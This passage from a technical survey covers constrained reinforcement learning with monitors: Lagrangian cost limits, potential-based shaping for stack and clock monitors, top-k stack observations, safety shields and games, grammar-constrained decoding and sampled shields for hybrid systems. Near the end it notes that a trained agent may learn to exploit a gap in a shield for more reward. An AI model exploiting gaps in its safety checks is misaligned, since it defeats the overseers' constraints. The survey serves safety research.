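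While λ is fixed, value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state, can in principle handle an infinite stack. Varricchione and colleagues note that it still converges on their infinite product because the rewards are bounded and discounted. The same reasoning applies to the combined reward r − λc, which is also bounded.

In the depth example, changing λ can make the robot alternate between going to depth 10 and staying out. For a given λ, a visit to depth k has value k − λ(1 − 0.98^k). The best choice is depth 10 when λ is below about 54.7 and staying out when λ is above that; no value of λ makes an intermediate depth best. Suppose λ starts at 50 with η = 10, and the robot always learns the best response. It goes to depth 10 for four updates, which raises λ to 55.3. It then stays out for two updates, which lowers λ to 54.3, and returns to depth 10.

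Over a long training run, the robot dives after about 27% of the updates, so the average over all its policies is the optimal mixture. But the final policy either stays out or dives, and diving has a violation probability of 18%. A designer who keeps only the final policy may therefore exceed the limit, even though the policies meet it on average during training.

A fixed penalty avoids these swings but gives no control over the limit. Quint and colleagues tried several fixed penalties for dithering on a simulated running robot. The highest return, about 2,500, came with a moderate penalty and 62 violations per episode. The largest penalty reduced violations to 17 per episode, but the return fell to 639.

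Mestres and colleagues control the constraint more directly. Let V be the violation probability minus its limit. At each update, their method finds the change ξ in the policy's parameters that is closest to the ordinary gradient step and satisfies

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. If V is well below zero, the violation probability may rise a little. Once it reaches the limit, the method permits only changes that do not raise it.

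The cost in this method can be any bounded function of the whole trajectory, so it can be the monitor's final verdict, whatever kind of memory the monitor uses. If the policy starts within the limit, then with high probability it stays close to the limit throughout training. But this guarantee requires many episodes. With the paper's bound and a failure probability of 0.001 per update, estimating the violation probability to within 0.01 takes about 166,000 episodes per update, and the bound for the gradient is even larger. Mestres and colleagues used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the theory's assumptions.

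### Charging for danger before a violation

A cost that arrives only at the violation is hard to learn from. The robot in the depth example makes its risky choice on the way down and pays, if at all, on the way up. Quint and colleagues address this with a dense cost, which adds a term for each change of the monitor's state:

c′_t = c_t + β (γΦ(q_{t+1}) − Φ(q_t)).

The potential Φ is higher the closer the monitor is to a violation. The agent therefore pays as it approaches danger and gets a refund when it retreats. They define

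Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/T_0),

where T(q) is the average number of steps from state q to the next violation under the current policy. The baseline T_0 is the episode length divided by the limit. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, T_0 is 40 steps. A state that is 40 steps from a violation on average has a potential of 0.5, and one that is 10 steps away has a potential of 0.84.

Over an episode of n steps, the added terms cancel except for β(γⁿΦ(q_n) − Φ(q_0)). If the final potential is zero, every policy's cost changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The change still affects the constraint, because the limit d is an absolute number. A starting potential of 0.5, for example, would lower every policy's expected cost by 0.5β and make the limit too lenient. The designer can avoid this by setting Φ(q_0) to zero, lowering the limit by the same amount as the cost, or checking the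 original cost against the limit.

The experimental evidence for dense costs is mixed. Quint and colleagues tested eight combinations of an Atari game and a constraint. In three of them, the setting with the fewest violations used the dense cost, but one of those three had no violations even without a penalty. In the simulated navigation tasks, the dense cost raised the return for a given level of violations only when the penalty was small.

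All these potentials were for finite automata, where the algorithm can estimate T(q) separately for each state. With a stack, most configurations occur rarely or never, so the designer needs a formula that covers them all. A natural candidate is the expected remaining cost. In the depth example, a robot that turns round at stack height h has a violation probability of

Φ(h) = 1 − 0.98^h.

With β = γ = 1 and a potential of zero after a violation, entering the first zone has a cost of 0.02 and entering the tenth has a cost of about 0.017, as in the linear program. On the way out, the negative costs for successful exits exactly balance the expected cost of failed ones, so the robot incurs the whole expected cost when it decides to go deeper.

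If exit success rates differ between zones, the monitor can store a running product of them with each stack symbol, just as an anticipatory monitor stores the state of a finite automaton. Suppose exits from A zones succeed 98% of the time and exits from B zones 95%. The stack BA⊥ then becomes (B, 0.931)(A, 0.98)⊥, and the potential is 1 − 0.931 = 0.069. A potential that depends only on whether the top symbol is A or B would be simpler, but it would give the same value to a robot in a single B zone as to one in a B zone with nine other zones still open beneath it.

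The potential also must not grow too fast with the stack, because the terms cancel over an infinite trajectory only if γ^tΦ(m_t) approaches zero. A potential between 0 and 1 always satisfies this condition, and so does one proportional to the stack height. A potential that doubles with each zone does not, so a robot that goes down forever would accumulate an ever larger shaping cost without violating the constraint.

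For real-valued variables, the potential can be computed from the shortest possible time to a violation. A motor with heat h can run for at least another 10 − h seconds, so with a baseline of 5 seconds, Quint and colleagues' formula gives a potential of 0.44 at a heat of 4 and 0.87 at a heat of 9. Using the shortest time instead of the average requires no estimates, and the potential does not change as the policy learns. However, the potential is the same whether the motor is resting or running. A learned potential could differ between the two modes by dividing the heat into intervals and estimating an average time for each interval and mode. If the steps differ in length, the shaping term must also use γ^τ, or the potentials no longer cancel.

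## Training with the monitor's memory: methods and results

A cost based on the monitor's configuration is useful for learning only if the agent can observe that configuration. Otherwise the agent receives different costs for the same action in what looks like the same state.

### Why the agent has to see the monitor

Suppose the robot in the nested hazard zones stands where an A zone and a B zone overlap, with a door out of each. It entered A first in half of its episodes and B first in the rest, and it must now leave the zone it entered last. If its policy takes only the robot's position as input, it violates this rule with probability 1/2 whichever door it chooses. Adding the top of the stack to the input lets the policy choose the right door every time.

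Learning also becomes harder. The standard Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after action a in state s, and updates it after every step. If the robot changes its route and now enters B first in 90% of episodes, the average cost of leaving through B's door rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the building is the same. The estimate for that door therefore depends on the robot's own earlier choices. In other words, the cost is non-Markovian, and the usual convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies. If the robot controls the order in which it enters, it could avoid the problem by always using the same order.

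Rewards can also depend on the agent's history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a reward of 1 at a marketplace if it previously collected gold and 1.1 if it collected platinum. The marketplace looks the same either way, so the agent needs the reward machine's state to predict its reward.

Some constraints also require the agent to observe how much time remains. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent must visit A and then B before its episode ends. From the same position, it can collect rewards elsewhere early in the episode but must head for its next target near the end. The agent therefore needs its position, the automaton's state and the remaining time.

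### Encoding a finite state, a stack or a counter

For a finite automaton, Quint and colleagues give the agent the monitor's current state as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that state and 0 in all the others. A learned layer compresses this vector to about log₂|Q| numbers, where |Q| is the number of monitor states, before it reaches the main network. For the no-dithering monitor, which has five states, the result is two numbers. If the translation function has its own memory, the agent needs that as input too.

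A stack has no fixed list of contents, so the designer has to choose how much of it to show. Varricchione and colleagues compare policies that see the whole stack with top-k policies. They count how many times larger each makes the table of a tabular learning algorithm, which stores a separate entry for every combination it can observe. Let g be the number of stack symbols and N the maximum height of the stack. For g ≥ 2, the factors are

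- whole stack: (g^(N+1) − 1)/(g − 1)
- top k symbols: (g^(k+1) − 1)/(g − 1).

With a single stack symbol, they are N + 1 and k + 1. The maximum height N grows with episode length, but k does not.

For a robot on a grid of 400 cells with two kinds of zone and at most 20 entries per episode, the numbers before any violation are:

| What the agent sees of the stack | Possible contents | Combined with 400 cells |
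|---|---|---|
| Top symbol | 3 | 1,200 |
| Top two symbols | 7 | 2,800 |
| Top five symbols | 63 | 25,200 |
| Height only | 21 | 8,400 |
| Whole stack | 2,097,151 | 838,860,400 |

Bester and colleagues' counting reward automata show the agent the value of each counter. This encoding is compact when the task is about counting. To check that n zeros are followed by n ones, a stack and a counter both need a number of configurations proportional to n. Counters do not help when order matters. Varricchione and colleagues show that any counting automaton that checks whether a word is followed by its reversal makes the policy grow exponentially with the length of the episode. They recommend choosing between the two machines case by case, unless a top-k policy is known to be good enough, in which case the top-k policy gives the smaller table.

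### A test for top-k policies

Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether a top-k policy can match a policy that sees the whole stack. It has three steps:

1. Run value iteration on the product with the whole stack.
2. Group the states that share the same environment state, machine state and top k symbols.
3. Check that all the states in each group have the same value and the same set of optimal actions.

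If the check succeeds, some optimal policy ignores everything below the top k symbols, so the agent loses nothing by not seeing it.

A top-k policy can be optimal even when the states it groups together fail the check. In the maze task, two stacks can have the same top symbol but record paths of different lengths. Discounting gives the longer way back a lower value, so the states fail the check even though the top symbol determines the next move in both. A top-k policy can be optimal as long as the states in each group share at least one optimal action. Equal values matter more for learning, because an algorithm that cannot distinguish two states averages what it learns about them.

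The test requires the transition probabilities, and value iteration never covers every state of an infinite product. Varricchione and colleagues suggest limiting the stack to the episode length. With ten entries per episode, the robot above has 2,047 stacks and about 800,000 combinations of stack and cell, which is manageable. With 20 entries it has about 840 million, and the top-k policy was meant to avoid state spaces this large. A designer can run the test on a small version of the task, but the result may not hold for the full one.

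The PaintWorld experiment tests a task in which the hidden stack symbols matter. The stack starts with one to five symbols, one for each paint stain, and the best action is to request exactly as many units of soap as there are stains. Five agents, each seeing a different number of symbols from one to five, trained for 500 episodes each. An agent that sees only two symbols, for example, cannot tell two stains from five. Rewards rose with every additional visible symbol, and only the agent that saw all five reached the optimum.

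### Replacing the stack with exit values

In Recursive Q-learning, Hahn and colleagues treat each stack symbol as a call to a component with several exits. Events before the call affect the agent's choices inside the component only through the reward it can expect after each exit, so the algorithm replaces the stack with a vector v of these expected future rewards, one per exit.

Suppose the robot is about to enter a zone with an east door and a west door. Its expected reward after leaving the zone is 8 if it uses the east door and 5 if it uses the west door. The algorithm subtracts the smaller number from both and stores (3, 0). Another stack might give expected rewards of 18 and 15, which also become (3, 0). The best behaviour inside the zone depends only on the difference, so the robot can use the same estimates for both stacks.

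The updates work as follows. Here α is the learning rate, v is the current vector and "next state" is the first state inside the component when the agent makes a call:

- At a call, the algorithm looks up the best estimate at each exit under v. It subtracts the minimum m to get the new vector v′, puts v on a stack and moves Q(s, v, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + m + max Q(next state, v′, ·).
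- At a return through exit i, it moves the estimate towards r + v(i) and takes the earlier vector back off the stack.
- At any other step, it makes the ordinary Q-learning update with v unchanged.

The program still keeps a stack, but the learner receives only v. If every exit value changes by less than ε, the value of each state inside the component also changes by less than ε, so a neural network can generalise between similar vectors. A tabular learner needs the vectors to be rounded, and in one experiment Hahn and colleagues rounded them to the nearest 0.001.

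Exit values suit the "seal" constraint, which forbids the robot from leaving an A zone after a "seal" event. Suppose a violation has a penalty of 50, and the robot is in a B zone that it can leave sealed or unsealed. If an A zone is open below it on the stack, the exit values for (unsealed, sealed) are (50, 0). If only B zones are open below, they are (0, 0), so two numbers replace a stack of any height. Exit values are a numerical version of the sets of safe exits in Walukiewicz's algorithm for pushdown games.

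A cost limit complicates this because Lagrangian training keeps changing the penalty λ. When λ rises from 50 to 60, the vector (50, 0) becomes (60, 0), and a table may have no estimates for the new vector. An algorithm could instead keep separate exit values for rewards and costs, but Hahn and colleagues studied only rewards. Their convergence proofs also cover only single-exit components and deterministic environments, so they give no guarantee for a monitored environment with random outcomes and several exits.

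### Encoding clocks

Roy and colleagues compare three finite encodings of clocks. A digital clock with a largest constant of 15 has 17 values, and the agent can choose among 16 waiting times, which gives 272 combinations. Dividing each time unit into steps of 0.2 gives 77 clock values and 76 waiting times, or 5,852 combinations. With two clocks, the number of readings grows with the square of the number of steps.

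In the corner-point encoding, the agent chooses a whole-number wait and a small move to a neighbouring region, which represents waiting slightly less or slightly more than a whole number. This encoding therefore needs no small time steps. Each wait has five such moves with one clock and nine with two clocks.

The resulting products are large, but the agents visited only a small part of them:

| Environment and machine | Digital clocks: product | Visited | Corner points: product | Visited |
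|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, six states | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, five states | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, first machine | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, second machine | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

In the second row, the agent with the corner-point encoding visited about one state in 8,000, and training took 84 seconds instead of 50 with digital clocks. Roy and colleagues attribute the small share of visited states to the many product states that no policy can reach. An algorithm can therefore build the product incrementally. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) does this because the full product may be too large to construct. Visiting few states is more of a concern for a safety constraint, because an unusual delay could take a trained agent to a reachable clock reading that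 it never met in training, where its action may be arbitrary.

### Learning from steps that never happened

Because the monitor's rules are known, an agent can also learn from each step what would have happened with a different stack. Suppose the robot leaves through A's door with A on top of its stack. The environment would have responded in the same way with B on top, but the monitor would have reported a violation. The algorithm can therefore add an imagined step with B on top of the stack and a cost of 1, so the robot learns about the violation without committing it.

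Roy and colleagues apply this method to clocks and call it counterfactual imagining. After each real step, they add imagined steps with nearby clock readings and with waiting times that satisfy the machine's guards. In the Taxi and Frozen Lake environments, this led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes, with both digital clocks and corner points. To save time, they kept only the 15 imagined steps with the highest rewards. This would defeat the purpose if the machine encoded a constraint, because the imagined violations would be discarded first.

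The method needs a manageable number of alternatives, but with a stack, every possible stack is one. The designer would therefore have to select a few, such as stacks with a different top symbol. Varricchione and colleagues left a pushdown version to future work.

### Finite monitors in constrained training

Quint and colleagues (2019) provided early evidence that showing the agent a monitor's state helps it satisfy a constraint. They compared an agent that saw the monitor's state with a baseline that did not, in 12 settings (two robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels) from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Both agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies, with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 25.

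Quint and colleagues state that the monitor-aware agent had higher return and lower cost in 6 of the 12 settings. Their figures support this if "cost" means the cost accumulated over all of training, which was lower in 11 settings. If it means violations in the last 25 episodes, the agent was better on both measures in only 4. In one pushing task, making the agent monitor-aware raised its return from 67% to 94% of an unconstrained agent's and cut its violations from 30% to 17% of the unconstrained agent's. But in one of the 6 settings, return rose only from 0.9% to 3.1% of the unconstrained agent's, so neither version had really learned the task.

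These results provide little evidence about whether memory helps. The monitor tracked how close the robot was to a hazard, using sensor readings that both agents already received. The benefit probably came from having a convenient summary of those readings, since the baseline wasn't missing any information about the past.

The Atari constraints depend on the past. In Breakout, the over-actuation constraint forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row. Violations fell from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps when the agent observed the monitor's state and received a fixed penalty of 0.001 per violation. Its average score was 297, against 272 for the baseline. However, the baseline has the same score for all three Breakout constraints, which suggests that it was not penalized for violating any of them. The comparison therefore combines the effects of the penalty and of observing the monitor's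 state. Training also set no limit on violations.

Manganaris and colleagues (2025) tested finite monitors on harder control problems. Their Automaton Constrained Q-Learning gives the agent the automaton's state and a list of current goals. It also replaces the usual sum of costs with the lowest safety value on the trajectory. The safety value is positive while the constraint holds and negative when it fails. If the values along a path are 0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6, the minimum is −0.2 and the path is unsafe. The agent learns an estimate Q_c of this minimum by moving it towards

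γ_c min(c, Q_c(next state, next action)) + (1 − γ_c) c,

where c is the current safety value and γ_c approaches 1 during training. Among the actions whose estimate is above 0, the agent then takes the one with the highest expected reward. It needs to learn only whether the minimum is positive or negative, which is easier than predicting a long sum of costs.

Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five million steps of training and five random seeds. On a task that required reaching a goal while always avoiding a region, the success rates were 100%, 95% and 85%. A hierarchical method that subtracted 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step succeeded in at most 15% of test episodes, and a reward machine that ended the episode at a violation succeeded in at most 4%. They also trained a policy for a robot arm with three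 goals and two obstacles. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated tests, and they then ran it on a real arm in a storage cabinet.

Success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6% when a sum of costs replaced the minimum. Success required reaching the goals as well as staying safe, so the failed episodes did not necessarily contain violations. The result shows that an agent can observe the right memory and still fail because its cost is too hard to learn.

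Constraining the expected minimum is also different from limiting the probability of a violation. A policy whose minimum is 0.5 in 70% of episodes and −1 in the other 30% has an expected minimum of 0.05. It satisfies the condition that the expected minimum be above 0, yet violates the safety rule in 30% of episodes. To limit the probability of a violation, a designer has to use the monitor's verdict as the cost.

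### Stacks and counters in reward experiments

Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on five main tasks that require a stack or a counter. All five reward completion, and none limits a cost. The agents used tabular Q-learning or a hierarchical version of it, except in WaterWorld.

| Task | Agents that learned it | Agents that did worse or failed |
|---|---|---|
| LetterEnv: see C as often as A | Top symbol; counter with counterfactual updates | Whole stack; plain counter |
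| One treasure, 5 × 5 maze | Top symbol; whole stack; plain counter | Counter with counterfactual updates |
| One treasure, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes | Top symbol | All others |
| Several treasures, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes | Top symbol | Whole stack |
| Eight deliveries, Q-learning | Top symbol | Top two symbols; whole stack |
| Eight deliveries, hierarchical | Top symbol; top two symbols | Whole stack |
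| WaterWorld, 20 × 20 | PPO with the top symbol | PPO alone; PPO with its own memory |

An agent that sees the whole stack also sees the top symbol, so it should eventually do at least as well as one that sees only the top symbol, but it has to learn many separate estimates. The plain counter agent had another problem in the larger mazes, where each step needed so many additions that many of its episodes probably ended at the time limit.

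In the delivery task, a random event at the start determines the order in which the agent must visit eight locations. In the hierarchical method, one policy sees the whole stack and chooses a subtask, and other policies, which see only the top symbol, carry out that subtask. With this method, the agent that saw two symbols learned fastest, probably because it could plan its next delivery while making the current one. With ordinary Q-learning, seeing the second symbol hurt the agent's performance.

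The WaterWorld experiment tests whether a neural network can do without the machine's memory. The agent first touches eight moving balls numbered 2 to 9, and the machine pushes "even" or "odd" onto its stack for each. The agent then has to touch a ball marked 0 or 1 to match each symbol as it comes off the stack. On a 17 × 17 map, the agent that saw the top symbol succeeded almost from the start. PPO with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next, improved but remained erratic. On a 20 × 20 map, the agent with the top symbol succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode, while the recurrent agent never learned the task. The recurrent agent had to discover the rule, remember up to eight symbols and learn to move at the same time. If a monitor already computes the memory a task needs, there is little reason to make the agent learn it too.

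Hahn and colleagues compared Recursive Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning that treated calls and returns as normal steps. In a cloud-computing task, the agent could run a job whole at a cost of 8 or split it into three smaller jobs that might crash or be interrupted. Recursive Q-learning quickly found the best strategy, with an expected total cost of 5.34, while Q-learning oscillated around a worse one.

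In another task, the agent had fallen into an infinitely deep cave and needed climbing equipment to get out. The quickest route to the equipment crossed traps that could drop the agent to a deeper level. Each component in this task had one exit, so an optimal policy could ignore the stack. Ordinary Q-learning still failed to improve. The reward remaining after a level depends on how many levels the agent still has to climb, so value estimates that ignore the stack average very different returns. An agent may therefore need the stack to learn values even if its optimal policy doesn't depend on it.

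The palindrome experiment is the closest of the three to a safety monitor. In a 3 × 3 grid, the agent had to reach the centre with a sequence of moves that reads the same forwards and backwards, and a pushdown automaton checked the moves. The automaton was nondeterministic, so the agent marked the middle of the sequence with a special action. For a safety constraint, a wrong mark could cause a false alarm but could not hide a violation, because the automaton accepts a sequence only if some correct mark would allow it.

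The agent received a reward of 50 for success, −5 for a rejected move and −1 for every other step. A neural-network version of Recursive Q-learning found an optimal strategy, while a standard deep Q-network did not. The rejection penalty is a fixed amount per violation and does not limit how often violations occur. Ignoring the step penalties, an attempt with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of violating the rule has an expected reward of 50 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward would choose it over earning nothing.

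### Clocks in reward experiments

Roy and colleagues ran each timed experiment ten times, for up to 300,000 steps. They compared digital clocks, time steps of 0.2 and 0.5, corner points, and an ordinary reward machine without waiting actions. The corner-point encoding often earned more reward than the others when the task required long waits, and its advantage over digital clocks was largest in a Frozen Lake task that needed precise timing. These results measure reward and do not show whether the agent kept a safe margin before each deadline.

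One experiment used an accept/reject monitor. A taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15 and then reach the destination within another 15. The agent did not reliably learn the task when its only reward was a 1 at the end, but it did when it also earned rewards for meeting each deadline.

A timed constraint monitor would give an untrained agent more to learn from than a reward for completing all three stages, because the agent would almost never earn that reward but would often incur a cost for missing a deadline. If the constraint applies only after the task starts, the more likely failure is that the agent learns not to start it. Training could then combine dense rewards for progress, such as those in Roy and colleagues' machine, with a separate cost for missed deadlines.

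### Richer monitors under a cost limit

None of these stack or clock experiments trains an agent to keep a cost under a limit, and experiments that do so with a pushdown monitor are hard to find. The stack experiments are evidence that agents can learn from rewards with a stack, but the evidence that monitors help agents stay within limits comes from work with finite automata.

The gap is smaller for clocks and real-valued variables. In Sootla and colleagues' experiments, the agent observes its remaining budget while learning to stay within a limit. This budget is a real-valued memory, though a simpler one than motor heat.

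*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction* (2021) combines a finite automaton with the remaining episode time, which amounts to one digital clock. It requires every episode, including training episodes, to satisfy the constraint with a set probability. To choose an action, its modified Q-learning algorithm calculates the worst-case probability of still satisfying the constraint from the current state. *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (2023) uses a similar product for constraints with time windows and accepts only trajectories that meet the original deadlines. Both papers address constrained problems with a simple timed memory, but neither includes a variable whose rate changes from mode to mode.

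### Why a good top-k policy may be unsafe

The top-symbol agents did well in the mazes because the top symbol determines the next correct move, but a safety constraint can depend on symbols much further down the stack. Suppose the robot is in a B zone and can take a shortcut that earns a reward of 1 but causes a "seal" event. In 98% of episodes, only B zones are open below it on the stack, and the shortcut is safe. In the other 2%, there is an A zone below, and sealing is a violation. A policy that observes only the top symbol can't distinguish these cases, because that symbol is B in both.

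| Requirement | Best reward with the top symbol | Best reward with the whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 per violation, no limit | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Violation probability at most 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| No violations | 0 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the top-symbol policy always takes the shortcut and loses 0.1 on average, so an experiment that measured only the penalised reward would show little difference. With a limit of 0.01, the same policy can take the shortcut only half the time, even though 98% of the shortcuts are safe. The policy with the whole stack takes every safe shortcut and can also take some unsafe ones within the limit.

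A designer who runs the test for top-k policies on the task reward alone will not detect this. Without a penalty, the shortcut is the best action for both kinds of stack and has the same value, so the top symbol passes the test. Once the penalty for a violation exceeds 1, the best action depends on whether an A zone is open below, and the top symbol fails. The penalty changes during Lagrangian training, so the designer must repeat the test at the final value of λ. Even then, the test covers only deterministic choices, while the best policy for a constrained problem may need to randomise differently for stacks with the same top symbols.

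Showing more symbols may not be enough, because the A zone could lie just below the last visible one. A better solution is to change what the monitor stores. With the extra bit of the anticipatory "seal" monitor, the robot sees (B, 1) when sealing is forbidden and (B, 0) when it is safe. A top-symbol policy then earns 0.99 under the limit of 0.01, the same as a policy that sees the whole stack, and the number of possible views rises only from three to four.

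## Blocking unsafe actions

A cost limit permits some violations even when training goes perfectly. A designer can rule them out by using the monitor's verdict to block actions before they take effect.

### Looking one step ahead

The simplest method is the one-step lookahead of Quint and colleagues, which skips any action that would put the monitor in a violating state. They tested it on eight combinations of an Atari game and a constraint. The agent was a deep Q-network, which ranks all the actions, so the system always had a next choice to try. With blocking switched on during evaluation, no constraint was violated in any of the eight. With blocking only during training, violations remained in seven. The table gives violations per 100 steps for the over-actuation constraint, which forbids four moves in a row in the same direction:

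| Game | Baseline | Blocking in training only | Blocking in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 13.59 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 9.74 | 8.30 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.88 | 14.62 | 0 |

Blocking lowered the score with two constraints, even though Quint and colleagues had modelled both on human strategies for staying alive. One keeps the Breakout paddle near the ball, and the other keeps the Space Invaders ship away from bullets. Agents scored 282 in Breakout and 734 in Space Invaders when blocking applied only in training, but 229 and 614 when it applied only in evaluation.

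The zeros depend on one condition, which these constraints always met: at least one action had to be safe.

### Dead ends and safety games

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a water tank for which that condition fails. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

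Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the valve has been closed for some time. One-step lookahead lets the agent open it:

| Time | Highest possible level | If the valve is open for the next second | If the valve is closed for the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 95 | At most 97 litres | Safe |
| 1 s | 97 | At most 99 litres | Breaks the three-second rule |
| 2 s | 99 | May overflow | Breaks the three-second rule |

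Opening the valve at 95 litres is a mistake even though it cannot cause a violation within the next second, because after two seconds the agent may have no safe action left.

Finding such mistakes in advance means solving a safety game, in which the environment may respond in any way its model allows. Each game state pairs a monitor state with a model state. An algorithm first removes every violating state. It then removes every state in which each action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The agent can stay safe forever from any state that remains. A shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is a remaining state.

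With the tank's level measured in whole litres, the first pass removes levels 98 and 99 when the valve must stay open for another second. The next pass removes 96 and 97 when the valve must stay open for two more seconds. The agent may therefore open the valve only at 93 litres or below. Similarly, it may close the valve only at 4 litres or above. The game has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second.

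The model has to include everything that the environment might do, but it needs no probabilities and can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, it can leave out how much energy the tank's heater uses at each level, which the agent learns without the shield's help. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would make a violation possible whatever the agent did next.

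A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, Seaquest and the tank. In one grid world, the robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, a rule that requires memory. The shielded agents committed no violations. They usually learned faster than unshielded agents, and in Seaquest they performed about as well.

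A shield blocks actions based only on what could happen, however unlikely. In the depth example, each exit from a zone fails with probability 0.02, so a shield would never let the robot enter a zone.

### Shields with a stack

If the monitor has a stack, shielding requires solving a pushdown game, which can take exponential time. A winning strategy for that game gives one safe action in each configuration. The shield can substitute that action for an unsafe choice, but an agent that always followed the strategy would have nothing to learn. To let the agent choose among all safe actions, the shield must identify every configuration from which a violation can still be avoided.

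There are infinitely many such configurations, so the shield can't list them, but in any pushdown safety game a finite automaton can recognise them by reading the stack contents. The shield can save this automaton's state alongside each stack symbol, as the anticipatory monitor does, so that it only has to check the top of the stack. Before each action, the shield works out which configurations could follow and allows the action if they are all safe.

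Suppose a one-way corridor leads to a door that causes a "seal" event, after which the robot may not leave an A zone. The anticipatory monitor reports the violation at the door, when the robot can no longer turn back. The shield has to stop the robot at the entrance to the corridor if an A zone is open anywhere on the stack, and let it through otherwise. If the robot has already caused a "seal", the shield must also keep it out of new A zones.

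If the robot can always reach the exit of its innermost zone, saving one bit with each stack symbol is enough here. The shield needs to distinguish four kinds of stack before a "seal" (empty, A on top, B on top with an A below, and B on top with no A below) and two afterwards (empty, and B on top with no A below). A grid of 400 cells therefore needs 2,400 table entries, however deeply the zones are nested. But in the worst case, the shield needs the sets of safe exits from Walukiewicz's algorithm, and there are exponentially many of them.

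A shield may also have to handle events that its model leaves out, such as a robot arm failing to grip an object. Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, call these events disturbances and ask how many a strategy can withstand. In one of their examples, a configuration with n symbols on the stack withstands n − 1 disturbances but not n. They prove that the agent always has a strategy that withstands as many disturbances as possible from every configuration, and that this strategy depends only on the current state and stack. Computing it can take triply exponential time, or doubly exponential time if the stack is only a counter. These results are about games and do not involve a learning agent.

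### Masking tokens in language models

Pushdown automata already block actions in deployed software, although they do so to enforce correct syntax. A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many applications need the text in a format such as JSON, where brackets can be nested to any depth. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program runs a pushdown automaton on the text so far and assigns zero probability to every token that would create a bad prefix.

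XGrammar is an open-source library for this. A model may have more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one against the stack at every step would be slow. For most tokens, the current position in the grammar is enough to determine whether the token is allowed, so XGrammar computes this in advance. It checks the rest against the full stack while the model generates text. For example, the token "]}" closes a list and then the object around it, so whether it is allowed depends on the symbol below the top of the stack.

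The method is a one-step lookahead with a pushdown monitor. It differs from a safety shield partly because no environment responds between tokens. The automaton's next configuration depends only on the chosen token, so there is no game to solve. If the automaton recognises every bad prefix immediately, the model can always complete the text.

With a length limit, the model can again reach dead ends. Suppose it may write at most 100 tokens and uses the first 60 to open 60 brackets. If each token closes one bracket, the model can close only 40 of them. A shield would compare the number of open brackets with the number of remaining tokens and make the model start closing them earlier.

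The second difference is that the constraint covers only a command's syntax, and a command to delete a file can be valid JSON. To block it for safety reasons, the monitor would have to check what the command does, and the designer would need a model of its consequences.

### Sampled shields for hybrid systems

With real-valued variables, even working out which states can follow an action may be undecidable. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, replace this calculation with simulation:

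1. Divide the range of each variable into intervals, so that the state space becomes a grid of cells.
2. Choose n evenly spaced values of each variable in every cell, which gives n² starting points for two variables.
3. Simulate each action from each point until the agent's next decision, and record which cells the simulations reach.
4. Solve the safety game on the cells.

The resulting shield looks up the current cell and allows the actions that are safe there in the game's solution. For a hybrid monitor, the grid must include the monitor's variables as well as the environment's.

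In the main example, an agent must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. The agent decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce takes away a random 3% to 15% of the ball's speed. With 3.6 million cells and 16 points per cell, the method took 19 minutes. JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state, took 41 hours on the same game. A coarser time step cut this to about 24 hours, but the initial state was then unsafe according to the shield.

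The sampled shield lacks JuliaReach's guarantee because a dangerous outcome may lie between two samples. Brorholt and colleagues found an unsafe run with four points per cell on a coarser grid, but none with 16.

The shields were tested with an agent that acted at random, since a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and never trigger the shield. The random agent completed a million episodes without a violation, so with 99% confidence, its violation probability is at most about five in a million per episode. This bound doesn't apply to other agents. A trained agent may spend most of its time in states that a random one rarely visits, and if a gap in the shield leads to more reward, the agent may learn to exploit it.

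The grid causes the opposite error. All states in a cell share the same allowed actions, so one dangerous state can block an action for the whole cell. The two errors can hide each other. For a circuit that raises voltage, the coarsest grid gave a shield when the method sampled two values per variable. With three or four values, the method found more transitions and classified the initial state as unsafe. Tests of the first shield found no violations, but it existed only because the samples had missed some transitions.

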